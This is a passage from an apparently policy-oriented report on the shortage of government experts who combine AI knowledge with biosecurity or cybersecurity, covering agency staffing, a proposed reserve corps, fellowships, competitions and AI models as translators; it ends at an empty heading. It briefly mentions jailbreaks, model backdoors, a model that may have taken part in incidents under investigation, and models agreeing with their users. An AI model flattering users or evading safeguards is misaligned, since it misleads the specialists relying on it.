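An agency could avoid most of the delay by completing the paperwork before an emergency. It could hire people on an as-needed basis and get them security clearances while they continued in their normal jobs, then call them in during an emergency. Consultants can remain available indefinitely, but an agreement under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more.

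The government can also contract with companies. Contractors don't face the same personal conflict rules as employees. The government can order work under an existing contract within a few weeks to a couple of months, though setting up a new contract can take much longer. Contractors aren't allowed to make decisions on the government's behalf. Agencies must also have enough expertise of their own to judge the contractors' work, so an agency with no AI specialists can't rely on contractors alone.

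### How 200 translators could become six

An example with invented numbers shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose 2,000 people in the United States have the AI security skills the government might need.

| Requirement | Invented share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| AI security skills | Starting pool | 2,000 |
| Working knowledge of a second domain | 10% | 200 |
| US citizenship | 40% | 80 |
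| A suitable clearance | 15% | 12 |
| No serious conflict of interest | 50% | 6 |

The calculation is:

2,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.50 = 6

Only the citizenship figure has any basis in data, since it is close to the 41% of AI-related doctorates that went to US citizens in 2022. In this example, the country has 200 translators, but the government can call on only six at short notice. If a third of those six knew biology, two would be available for a biological emergency.

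The next table shows what would happen if the government changed one share and left the others alone. These numbers are invented too.

| Reform | Share before | Share after | People available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training more AI experts in a second domain | 10% | 15% | 9 |
| Finding ways to use more noncitizens | 40% | 60% | 9 |
| Clearing people before an emergency | 15% | 60% | 24 |
| Resolving more conflicts of interest | 50% | 75% | 9 |

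The shares multiply, so raising any one by half has the same effect. Clearing people in advance helps most here because that share starts low and the government could raise it a lot. Clearing them might take a year, but it requires no new scientific training. Using more noncitizens would probably be harder than it appears from the table, since they would also need an alternative to the normal clearance.

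The reforms are also more effective together. Clearing 60% of the eligible people and resolving conflicts for 75% of them would make 36 people available. Adding the training would bring the total to 54. Training alone would add only three people, since most of the newly trained experts would face the same barriers as existing experts.

The calculation is wrong if the shares overlap. Multiplying the share of citizens by the share of the whole pool with a clearance would count the citizenship rule twice, because everyone with a clearance is already a citizen. The 15% in the example is therefore the share of citizens who have a clearance. If 15% of the whole pool had one, those 300 people would make up 37.5% of the 800 citizens, and the final number would be 15 instead of 6.

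People with a second domain may also differ from other AI experts. Many cybersecurity specialists have worked for the armed forces, intelligence agencies or defence contractors, so they may be more likely to have a security clearance. Suppose 40% of the 80 citizens in the example, or 32 people, had one. If many of them worked at federally funded research centres and so owned no shares in AI companies, perhaps 75% of the 32 would have no serious conflict of interest. The government could then call on 24 people, even if the averages for the whole pool were unchanged.

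Other connections between the shares would make matters worse. Many of the people with the most recent experience of frontier models work for AI companies, and they are also likely to own company stock or to be foreign citizens. The few experts who pass every test could therefore be the ones who know least about the model that caused the emergency. The example also assumes that every expert is willing to serve and that their employers will release them.

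### What the agencies had in late 2025

The government had good specialists in 2025, but few in any one place. CAISI had just over 20 staff, including experts in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. They tested models and studied jailbreaks, hidden backdoors and the security of AI agents. One person LawAI and its partners interviewed called CAISI the government's leading group for assessing AI.

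A team of that size could lose most of its expertise in a particular combination of fields if one or two people left. CAISI's work became more urgent in 2026, when it tested Anthropic's safeguards during the Fable dispute. Britain's AISI, which does similar work for a much smaller country, had more than 100 technical staff by then.

The NSA and CISA had many people skilled in cybersecurity but, according to one interviewee, too few who could manage projects combining it with AI. An engineer newly arrived from an AI company would probably not know how to run a project inside the government, so LawAI suggests training some existing staff for management roles.

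The same person said that AIxBio experts were leaving the government, but that some remained at the national laboratories and at NIST, including at CAISI. Another interviewee thought the laboratories had more AI expertise than most people realise, but also had difficulty recruiting.

AI specialists hired by the government don't always stay. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024. By late 2025, some had resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave with pay. A general hiring freeze made it harder to replace them, although it exempted jobs in national security and public safety.

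### The White House biosecurity team

The loss of biology experts was especially severe at the White House. The Washington Post reported in August 2026 that up to 30 people had worked on biological security there by the end of Joe Biden's presidency. According to The Daily Beast (2026), the Post found that under Donald Trump, at times nobody there worked only on these threats.

*Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), the Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the story, attributes the figure of 30 to three former officials, two of whom had worked for both presidents and one only for Biden. The officials spoke anonymously, and 30 was the team's size at its largest, so the number is best treated as approximate.

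The remaining staff changed often. The Daily Beast lists a junior fellow without a security clearance, an Air Force doctor who also advised the White House medical office, a part-time researcher and two CIA employees with little expertise in the subject. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026) adds that the part-time researcher worked for RAND. The White House would have had trouble using even a gifted fellow who couldn't read the relevant intelligence.

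Outside the White House, the administration closed an NSA unit for health security and broke up teams working on biological threats at the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The 30 people who left the White House had coordinated the work of many agencies. The government still had biologists after they left, but it had lost people who knew which biologists to call and how to get agencies to work together.

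Staff shortages may have slowed policy-making. Trump had asked for new rules on screening DNA orders by August 2025, but they had still not appeared a year later, according to *США усиливают биобезопасность из-за риска применения ИИ для создания патогенов* (2026), a Russian summary of the Post's reporting. The rules came out in November 2026, about 15 months late. Disagreements about the policy could also have delayed them.

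A White House spokesperson told the Post that the administration was committed to AI and biological safety and had been developing policy for more than a year. OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risks. These briefings could help officials catch up, but OpenAI has an interest in how the government regulates its models.

In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) called on Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update national strategies before the next crisis. Rebuilding the White House team would probably cost little compared with a large agency. It may be harder to persuade experienced people that their jobs will last.

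### CISA's losses and the November hiring drive

CISA protects civilian government networks and helps companies defend power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, left in the first months of Trump's second term. IBTimes UK, citing Axios and Nextgov, reports that around 600 of them took buyouts and that almost all the senior officials left.

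These losses matter for AI emergencies even if few of the people who left knew much about AI, because experienced security specialists are probably the quickest to train as translators. CISA's new recruits may be just as able, but they will need time to learn how the agency works with other departments and with infrastructure companies.

In June 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. By September, CISA was preparing to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild its core teams, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). In October, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argued that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise.

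The White House announced a larger hiring drive on 25 November. It said CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles, expected to add over 400 more in the coming months and had waived the usual limits on hiring. The White House is also adding cyber experts to its own teams and moving them under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council.

Together, the 200 people already hired and the 400 expected match Mullin's estimate of what CISA needed, but they would not replace everyone who left. At a congressional hearing on 19 November, speakers cited figures showing that CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Hiring another 400 would leave the agency about 600 short of its earlier size if that count already included the 200 recruits, or about 400 short if it did not. The gap could also grow if more people leave.

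The total is a poor measure of expertise in both AI and a risk domain. A few people who understood both AI and infrastructure security might help more in an AI emergency than a hundred recruits in other jobs. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in September that he cared more about having the right people in the right roles than about reaching a particular number. That priority is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge his success without knowing what skills the new staff have.

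Recruitment could also be harder than before the cuts. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, warned that people might not want to return after officials had publicly criticised the agency and pushed staff out. Restoring trust would take longer than waiving hiring limits, which the government can do in a day.

### Would a reserve corps work?

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. Experts from companies, universities and research groups would join before an emergency, get security clearances and train with government agencies. They would stay in their normal jobs until the government called them. LawAI considers this its only recommendation that might meet the need by itself.

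The corps need not be expensive. Suppose it had 200 members, another invented number. A first Top Secret clearance typically costs at least a little over $5,000, so clearing them all at that price would cost about $1 million. Calling up every member for 30 working days at the top rate for temporary experts would cost roughly $3.8 million, while employing them permanently at that rate would cost $32.6 million a year in salaries alone. The corps would also have to pay for an office, training exercises and clearance renewals, but the total would still be small for a federal programme.

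Getting the members to work together would be harder. Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion about who is in charge and what each person should do. The proposed remedy is regular exercises, perhaps twice a year, held around AI conferences that many members would attend anyway. The exercises could also let experts in AI, biology and cybersecurity develop a shared language before an emergency.

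Employers might refuse to release their staff. A company whose model was involved in an attack would want its best people working on its own response. The government could protect reservists' jobs, as it does for military reservists, but the company would still need them. A corps that relied too heavily on a few AI companies could lose many members just when it needed them.

Company employees might also use their position to favour their employer or learn a competitor's secrets. LawAI suggests limiting what information they can see and keeping them away from policy decisions. These limits would work well for a narrow technical task, such as finding out how an attacker altered a model. They would be harder to maintain in a dispute like the one over Fable, where a technical judgement about the jailbreak largely determined whether officials should restrict a company's product.

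The government would also have to decide where to house the corps. The White House could attract talented people, but a new president or a change of priorities could end the programme, as the fate of the biosecurity team suggests. The Department of Energy has many scientists but does not specialise in emergencies. CAISI understands the technology, but it was already overstretched in 2025 and has little experience of crisis response.

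The Department of Homeland Security is used to emergencies and includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). But some researchers at leading AI companies told LawAI that they would be less willing to join a programme there, because of the department's bureaucracy and their objections to some of its work. The cuts at CISA have probably made the department less attractive.

A reserve might have added little in the Fable dispute because CAISI and the NSA already had suitable experts. A reserve helps only if officials know whom to call and are willing to wait for an answer. It would be most useful alongside a small permanent staff, in fields where the government has too few experts.

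Congress could set up a corps by passing a law that funds it and allows higher pay, the option LawAI prefers. Alternatively, the Office of Personnel Management could create a new Schedule A exception and an agency could start a programme office. This would probably be quicker but give less freedom over pay.

Some existing programs do part of what a reserve of AI experts would do. The Department of Homeland Security has a Surge Capacity Force that moves staff into emergency work, and the Defense Department can borrow employees from companies through its Public-Private Talent Exchange. The US Tech Force has shown that the government can recruit many private-sector engineers, but it puts them to work before any particular emergency, whereas a reserve would keep them on call. MeriTalk's and IBTimes UK's accounts of the November announcement describe new staff for CISA and the White House but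 don't mention a reserve.

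## Fellowships, competitions and career changes

A reserve corps could only call up people who already understand both AI and a second field. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's biosecurity strategy, and Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience each started with a doctorate in another field and learned the rest mostly at work. Several fellowships now try to speed up such career changes, and the US military's research agency has tried a competition.

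### From cancer biology to testing AI

Guerra trained as a cancer biologist and earned her doctorate at Harvard. According to FAS's *Steph Guerra*, she then held a fellowship at the National Academies, where she worked on diversity in science, and another at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where she worked on opioid management and cancer care. Neither fellowship involved weapons or AI, though both presumably taught her how government works.

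Steph Guerra told RAND (2026) that the pandemic hit about six months after she started a federal job, so she probably started in the second half of 2019. The pandemic led her to switch to biosecurity. She also held a fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks, where she worked on ending governments' biological weapons programmes, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Steph Guerra*. She became senior policy adviser for biosecurity at the White House science office, according to NCMBC's *Bio*.

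AI was the last field Guerra entered. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Steph Guerra* reports that she led strategic partnerships at CAISI, the AI testing centre inside NIST, under both Biden and Trump. Since Biden left office in January 2025, she must have joined by then, at most about five and a half years after she entered government. By August 2026 she was at RAND and had published its strategy.

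Guerra says that at NIST she built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks. Someone who leads partnerships has to understand what testers need and what AI companies can offer, but doesn't have to train a model. She seems to have kept her expertise in biology and added what Collins would call interactional expertise in AI. At RAND she works in the same centre as AI engineers, who can do the technical work.

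### From machine learning to biosecurity

The University of Cambridge page *Mr Richard Moulange* lists a master's degree in mathematics, with a final year in statistics and machine learning, followed by doctoral research in biostatistics. He built AI models to help doctors understand and treat breast cancer, so he knew some genetics before he thought about weapons, but he told 80,000 Hours that he struggles to see how anyone could misuse the cancer research.

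During his doctorate, Moulange was president of a student group that connects researchers with policymakers, according to CSaP's *Richard Moulange*. In 2023 he took a fellowship at GovAI, where he was the only person working on biology. FAS's *Richard Moulange* mentions two papers from that period, one on the risks and benefits of open-source AI and one on how to govern biological design tools. The second paper let him use what he knew about machine learning while he learned about biological risk.

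Moulange then worked as a contractor for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and joined its staff before finishing his doctorate. Contracting lets both sides find out whether someone suits a new field without a large commitment, and he says the centre relies on it heavily. By January 2026, about two and a half years after the GovAI fellowship, he was the centre's AI and biosecurity policy manager. Wiblin, who interviewed him that month for 80,000 Hours, notes that he has since gone on secondment to the British government.

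Moulange's route isn't really comparable with Guerra's, though it looks faster. Moulange already had the AI skills and some biology, and the job required him to learn about pathogens, past weapons programmes and policy, but not how to grow a virus. Guerra changed fields twice, first to biosecurity and then to AI.

Moulange also belonged to a small invitation-only group that meets every Monday in Cambridge. Grace Braithwaite, then moving from hospital medicine to an operations job, joined when she had only just heard of biosecurity. She credits Moulange and the other members with inspiring her to leave medicine. She co-founded the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in November 2023 and began working there full-time two years later. Regular conversation with people in the field seems to have helped her in some of the ways it helped Collins among the physicists.

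These are all success stories. Think tanks rarely profile people who spent two years on a second field and then gave up, so these examples can show that a route exists but not how often it works.

### From computer security to AI

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking AI systems, changed fields during his doctorate. At the University of California, Berkeley, he published work in 2014 and 2015 on defeating defences meant to stop hackers from hijacking a running program. By 2016 he was publishing attacks on speech recognition and on neural networks that classify images. He finished the doctorate in 2018 and joined Google's AI research group, then moved to Anthropic in 2025.

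Carlini had to learn how neural networks work and how to calculate the small input changes that make them fail. The rest of the job was familiar, since he was still looking for ways round defences that other people had proposed. 80,000 Hours argues that this habit of thinking like an attacker is the part that takes years to develop. Carlini's case fits that argument, although few doctoral students in any field have been as productive.

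### What the fellowships offer

The AIxBio fellowship in Cambridge is the programme most clearly aimed at producing people who know both AI and biology. The fellowship organisation ERA runs it with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. Moulange, who has supported ERA's work, says the fellowship helps machine-learning specialists learn about biosecurity and biologists learn to code and do work relevant to AI safety.

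*Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes the first round, in early 2026, as eight weeks of full-time research with a mentor. The summer round lasted ten weeks, according to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026). Fellows received the equivalent of £34,125 a year, or about £6,560 for ten weeks, plus housing and travel. *ERA:AI Winter 2027 Fellowship* offers £10,000 for ten weeks on AI alone but doesn't list housing, so the two fellowships may be worth about the same.

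The Horizon Fellowship places people who know AI, biotechnology or another new technology in US government offices and think tanks. Rutgers University advertises it to students as one to two years of paid policy work, with ten weeks of part-time remote training. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate* gives the number of fellows. Anthropic runs a four-month research fellowship, described in *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*.

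| Programme | Length | Cohort size | Who can apply | Pay | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIxBio fellowship | 8 weeks, later 10 | Not stated | Anyone aged 18 or over | £34,125 a year pro rata, plus housing | About half of the first cohort in biosecurity jobs |
| Horizon Fellowship | 1–2 years | 35 in 2026 | People who can work in the US and have shown an interest in new technology | $78,000 to over $190,000 a year | More than 80 fellows placed since 2022 |
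| Anthropic fellowship | 4 months | Not stated | Engineers and researchers | Funded, amount not stated | Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers; over 40% joined Anthropic |

None of these results shows how much the programme contributed. Braithwaite reported the AIxBio figure impressively soon, about two months after the first cohort finished in March 2026. But half of a cohort of six would be much weaker evidence than half of a cohort of thirty, and some fellows may already have had a biosecurity job, or been about to get one, when they arrived. A biosecurity job also doesn't necessarily involve AI. Braithwaite helped to launch the fellowship and has an interest in its success.

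Horizon's figure counts people who took up a placement, so it measures participation in the programme. A better measure of the programme's success would be how many fellows still work in government or technology policy several years later.

Anthropic's figures are the most detailed, but we can learn little about AI security from them because the first cohort worked on subjects such as misaligned AI agents and how to respond quickly to jailbreaks. Anthropic planned to cover AI security, among other areas, as it expanded the programme in 2026. A company that hires its own fellows may also have picked people it already wanted to employ.

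### Learning the words and doing the work

The programmes also differ in how much practice they give. Horizon's ten weeks of part-time, remote training can teach a biologist how Congress works and whom to ask about what. The placement then gives fellows a year or more of practice, mainly in policy. A fellow with a doctorate in virology may finish the programme good at explaining technical issues to policymakers but without having learned to test an AI model.

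Fellows on the AIxBio programme carry out one research project, which is enough to learn how to ask a useful question in the new field and perhaps to publish an answer. They work in an office, so someone from machine learning will not pick up laboratory skills. What fellows gain also depends heavily on the project they choose. For example, a biologist who spends ten weeks on a policy paper will not learn to build the software that runs an AI evaluation.

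Short courses mostly teach vocabulary. 80,000 Hours' suggestions for experienced security professionals include a week-long AI security bootcamp and a course in AI strategy, but it doesn't say what happened to people who took them. A week may be enough for someone who already knows how to attack a network, because they mainly need to learn how AI models differ from the systems they know, but it is only an introduction for someone who knows neither field.

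80,000 Hours also advises experienced people to start applying for jobs right away and learn about AI as they go. If this is right, the job itself is their best training, and fellowships are most useful to people who can't yet get hired.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, instead set a task that required both security and machine learning, offered large prizes and left the teams to find the right people. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran from August 2023 to August 2025.

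Each team had to build a system that could find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real programs. In the final, a working repair earned more points than proof that a flaw existed, and teams scored less if they took longer. Because repairs had to work, the scoring discouraged teams from submitting whatever a language model suggested.

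Seven teams won $2 million each in the semi-final in August 2024 and had a year to improve their systems. In the final, those systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

| Place | Team | Prize | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | $4 million | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | $3 million | A US security company |
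| 3 | Theori | $1.5 million | AI researchers and security professionals in the US and South Korea |

The competition gave people two years of practice on a problem that neither field could easily solve alone. Security tools can test a program with millions of inputs, but they can't show how to repair it well. A language model can propose a repair, though it may also report a flaw that doesn't exist. A team that combines the two needs someone who knows when to trust each.

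However, the scores rank systems, not people. A team could have done well because its members learned each other's fields, or because its security experts and AI engineers worked separately and combined the results. Either would have satisfied DARPA, which wanted better tools for defenders, but only the first would have increased the number of people with expertise in both fields.

Competitions in AIxBio are much smaller. BlueDot Impact's *AI x Bio Hackathon*, which Braithwaite's hub helped to organise, had online prizes totalling $4,000, a thousandth of what Team Atlanta won. It was open to people with no biosecurity experience, so it served more to attract newcomers than to train experts.

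A larger biological contest would be possible for some tasks. For example, teams could compete to build software that recognises disguised toxin sequences, and a computer could mark the results. The organisers would have to control who saw the sequences, as IBBIS does for the Microsoft study, which would make it harder to open the contest to everyone.

### Obstacles to changing fields

Some security professionals distrust claims about AI because vendors have sold them "AI" products for more than a decade, and many of those products did very little. Their employers also expect them to focus on this week's ransomware and data breaches, which are more urgent than a warning about what models may do in two years. Attacking a model, or watching one attack a simulated network, would probably persuade them more than another report.

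Newcomers to biosecurity have far fewer recent cases to study than newcomers to cybersecurity, because much of the evidence is classified and experts keep some details to themselves. When Wiblin asked about ricin in the interview, for example, Moulange declined to discuss how to derive it. A student of hacking, by contrast, can practise on a copy of a real company's network and read about real attacks. Moulange says that Anthropic and OpenAI now both publish reports roughly every six months on how hackers have misused their models, and that he would like to see an equivalent for chemical weapons.

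An open fellowship can teach screening, outbreak detection and the design of harmless tests, but mentors can't tell fellows exactly where past weapons programmes went wrong if that information is secret. Moulange says experience in national security and biological defence is particularly rare, and is keen to hear from people who have spent twenty years in intelligence work and want to leave government.

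Both fields also lack senior people. According to 80,000 Hours, AI security has far more junior than senior talent, and many organisations have few staff with practical security experience. A newcomer may therefore get little feedback and has to be comfortable working alone, which suits an experienced engineer better than a recent graduate. Moulange thinks AI companies sometimes ask for too much experience by looking for leaders with decades of it, and urges junior people who know the subject well not to underestimate what they can contribute.

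A shortage of mentors particularly constrains short fellowships. ERA's promise to match each fellow with an expert is valuable, but the experts who can supervise AIxBio research often also build the tests, so they have to divide their time, as the first bioinformaticians did.

Knowledge of AI goes out of date so quickly that the models in use could easily change during a ten-week fellowship. 80,000 Hours warns that some work in AI security won't stay useful for long. Knowledge of how viruses spread or how networks fail lasts longer. A person who learns AI as a second field therefore has to keep learning it, and Moulange thinks that doing so is what distinguishes the best people in biosecurity.

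### Which field to learn first

In cybersecurity, the evidence favours learning security first and then AI. 80,000 Hours explicitly recommends this order, and says that people with experience in hardware, infrastructure security or verification are closer to qualified than almost anyone starting from scratch. Nobody seems to have tested this advice by following trainees who start with security and trainees who start with AI.

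In biology the evidence is mixed. MATS, a research training programme, lists a mentor who earned a doctorate in virology, worked on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light and now heads AI research at SecureBio. Another mentor, Nelly Mak, studied the animal hosts of viruses and then HIV before testing AI models at SecureBio, according to MATS's *SecureBio AI*. Guerra also moved from biology to AI. RAND's *Biosecurity Research Resident* asks for a doctorate in a biological or computational field and at least three years' experience for a specialist post on AI-enabled biological tools. It also lists knowledge of machine-learning software.

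This pattern exists partly because a biologist can learn to question a model in a few weeks, while a programmer would need years in a laboratory to know how experiments go wrong. Moulange also points out that biosecurity is the older and larger field, so it has more candidates for retraining.

Building an evaluation requires software skills that many biologists lack. SecureBio's mentors ask that fellows who want to work on evaluations have experience engineering with language models as well as knowledge of biosecurity. Moulange's career suggests that someone from machine learning can learn enough about biological risk for policy work in two or three years, without working in a virology laboratory. The better field to start in probably depends on whether the job is to judge an experiment, build an evaluation or advise a minister.

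The AIxBio fellowship takes both biologists and machine-learning specialists. If its organisers published separate results for each group, including what participants were doing a year or two later, they would provide the first direct comparison of the two.

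## Mixed teams, generalists and AI models as substitutes

Fellowships and career changes produce only a few experts in both AI and a risk domain at a time, so many organisations will have to manage with one or two, or none. These organisations could put specialists from both fields in one team, hire people who know a little about many fields, or let specialists ask AI models about whatever they don't know.

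### Specialists who work side by side

RAND chose to build a mixed team. Guerra says its biosecurity experts, AI engineers and policy analysts all "sit under one roof". She divides the risk from AI and biology into three parts: help with acquiring a biological weapon, help with getting round controls on materials, and the design of weapons that don't exist in nature. To cover all three, one person would need to know AI, laboratory work, DNA screening and protein design. A team can divide the work, and can replace a departing member more easily than an agency could replace its only translator.

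This is RAND's account of its own team, and nobody has compared the team's work with that of specialists who work separately. An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble gives some evidence of what mixing specialists achieves, though in a very different kind of work. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues first reported it in a 2025 working paper, *The Cybernetic Teammate*. The published version covers 791 staff who took part in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024.

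Each participant worked on a real product problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial employee. About half had an AI tool based on GPT-4 and an hour's training in using it. Expert judges then scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Gain in quality over one person without AI |
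|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | |
| A pair without AI | 115 | 0.24 standard deviations (about 6%) |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 standard deviations (about 10%) |
| A pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 standard deviations (about 10%) |

Pairs without AI did better than individuals, but 6% is a small gain for twice as many people. One reason, according to research on teams, is that each new member brings knowledge but also makes the work harder to coordinate and leaves each person feeling less responsible for the result. Someone also has to notice that a colleague knows something relevant and get the team to use it. Procter & Gamble's executives said that even finding a time for technical and commercial staff to meet was a problem.

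The pairs didn't always combine their knowledge, either. Without AI, their proposals tended to be mainly technical or mainly commercial, and the researchers suspect that the more influential partner had prevailed. The evidence for this split is thin, because the pairs scored 0.564 on a statistic that is higher when results fall into two clusters, barely above the 0.556 that a flat distribution would give. But the same thing could happen in a safety team, where a confident AI engineer might settle a question that the biologist should have answered.

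Most of the partners hardly knew each other and had only a day together, so the experiment is better evidence about teams assembled for an emergency than about teams like RAND's. Coordination probably gets easier with time. In Leahey's study of interdisciplinary scientists, those who kept the same collaborators lost less output.

A translator could make coordination easier. If five AI specialists and five biologists all have to understand one another, 25 pairs of people must communicate across fields. If they all go through one translator, only ten pairs must, and one person in each pair already knows both fields. But everyone then depends on the translator, whose mistakes reach both groups, and neither group is well placed to notice them.

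The Procter & Gamble results weakly suggest that a pair needs at least one person who knows the joint task to do better than people working alone. Pairs in which someone regularly developed new products did 0.31 standard deviations better than similar people working alone, while pairs without such a member did only 0.02 better. But there were so few pairs of each kind that chance could easily explain the difference.

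A team that works together long enough may produce its own members who understand both fields. Schwinger's physicists learned the radio engineers' way of working while building radar with them. Britain's AISI hires specialists in either field, who can learn from each other over several years. A team that first meets on the day of an emergency doesn't have time for this, so it has a much greater need for someone who already knows both fields. The scores in the AI Cyber Challenge aren't enough to determine how much a team needs such people.

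### CISA's search for generalists

Unlike a translator, who knows two fields well, a generalist knows something about many. In September 2026 Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said he wanted to recruit generalists to help defend critical infrastructure. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," he said (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). The agency has limited resources, and an expert on water systems is less useful in a week when hackers are attacking hospitals.

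Staffing figures support his view. The US government recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, and CISA has ten regional offices. According to a CISA job advertisement, a region can have four to six cybersecurity advisers, which would make 40 to 60 across the country. Putting one specialist for each sector in every region would take 160. Regions could share specialists, but then an adviser might be a long flight away when a local power company needed help.

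The advertisement also points out that a threat to one part of the country's infrastructure can quickly affect other sectors. An adviser who knows only hospitals may not ask what happens to them if the water company's pumps stop. This is the best argument for generalists, because it doesn't depend on CISA being short of money.

Andersen also doubts that work should be organised by sector. In March he said that working relationships, rather than official designations, should decide which agency leads with a sector, according to CyberScoop. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA is shifting its attention from sectors to the systems that attackers are most likely to target. In Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026), Andersen gives the example of a large bank, where the bulk payment system matters far more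 to the country than keeping a particular branch open.

But protecting particular systems seems to call for more specialist knowledge. A generalist can see that a bank's payment system matters more than a branch. Working out whether that system would survive an attack takes someone who knows how it operates, what it depends on and how the bank would run without it.

The security company Dragos made a similar point about water in testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2024). It said that defending the computers that control water equipment requires understanding that environment. An adviser used to office networks might recommend installing an update at once, without realising that this means shutting down a pump. Dragos sells this kind of expertise, and it testified more than two years before Andersen described his plan, so its testimony is a reason for caution but doesn't establish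 whether CISA's approach is sound.

CISA could reply that it doesn't have to employ all the specialists itself. The company that owns a system usually knows it best, and other government departments are responsible for particular sectors. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* reports that CISA intends to help these departments act locally and to better equip its own regional advisers. A generalist would then arrive first and know which specialists to call.

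Relying on generalists works only if they have experienced colleagues to call. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the staff CISA lost included members of its red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses before real attackers do. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), former White House cyber coordinator Michael Daniel says CISA lacks "the bench strength" to keep policymakers informed about new threats. He was speaking in May about the agency as a whole, but a shortage of experienced colleagues would make a generalist's job harder too.

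Generalists may be a better answer to the shortage of AI knowledge. Andersen said in June that President Trump's executive order on AI would change the minimum skills CISA needs, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*. The agency could probably teach 50 advisers to recognise when an incident involves AI and what evidence to save, but it would have much more trouble finding 50 people who could work out why the AI behaved as it did. The recruitment is too recent to show whether the new advisers give better help than sector specialists would have.

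### Asking a model about the other field

An AI model appears to be the cheapest way to help specialists in AI and a risk domain understand each other. It is available at any hour, can explain virology in terms that suit a programmer, and can answer the same question repeatedly. Using one also avoids paying a salary or arranging a visa.

The results of the Procter & Gamble experiment are encouraging. Without AI, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, and the judges didn't mark proposals down for leaning either way. People whose jobs seldom involved product development also gained from AI, by 0.32 standard deviations. One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it.

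AI improved the work of individuals by 0.37 standard deviations but that of pairs by only about 0.15. The researchers reason that the 0.15 is help anyone would get, and that the rest, about 60% of the gain for individuals, came from AI supplying what a human partner otherwise would have. They call this estimate indicative because pairs and individuals used AI in different ways.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone learned the other field. Many participants kept more than three quarters of their AI tool's text in their final proposals, so technical and commercial staff may have submitted similar ideas because both groups were using GPT-4's. The researchers ask whether AI adds to people's knowledge or only gives them temporary access to it, but nobody tested what participants knew after they stopped using the tool.

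The judges rated early ideas for consumer products, which can be promising even if some technical details are wrong. A mistake about whether a model's answer would help someone make a virus is much more serious. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the Harvard institute involved and had earlier employed one of the researchers as a consultant, though the researchers say they kept full intellectual independence.

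A person who doesn't know a field often can't tell when a model's explanation of it is wrong. The experiment tested a similar kind of judgment by having participants come up with five ideas and choose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose the judges' top-rated idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% expected by chance.

The AI users' chosen ideas were still better on average, because AI had improved all five. That should satisfy a company looking for a new razor. But AI also made people worse at telling good ideas from bad, and a safety team may care more about rejecting the one bad answer than about the average.

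The researchers suggest that models tend to agree with their users, and that people may think less hard about ideas they didn't develop themselves. AI users were 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect to place in the top 10%, so overconfidence doesn't seem to have been the cause. They apparently doubted their work but didn't know where the faults were.

These people worked in their own industry. Outsiders would probably do worse, like the unconnected social scientists who marked Collins's test and the novices who followed bad advice from models in the biology trial. Neither case directly measures how often a specialist in one field accepts a false explanation of something in another field, which is the figure an agency would most want.

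Better models should help, and GPT-4 was already old by 2026. As an invented example, suppose an old model is wrong 20% of the time and its user catches half of the mistakes, so 10% of its answers mislead. A new model is wrong only 5% of the time, but its user has come to trust it and catches only a tenth of the mistakes, so 4.5% of its answers mislead. AI could thus become more useful as a translator even as users catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

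Safeguards are another obstacle, because AI companies train their models and filters to block questions about dangerous pathogens or ways to break into a network, which biosecurity and security specialists may need to ask. Companies can give trusted users wider access, but arranging it takes time. In an investigation like the one at OpenAI, the model may also have taken part in the events it is helping to explain.

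A specialist can reduce these problems by using a model to prepare for a conversation with a human expert. The model can supply the vocabulary, summarise the background and suggest questions. The expert then spends 20 minutes correcting misunderstandings instead of an afternoon teaching the basics, and can help many more people.

### A small circle of experts

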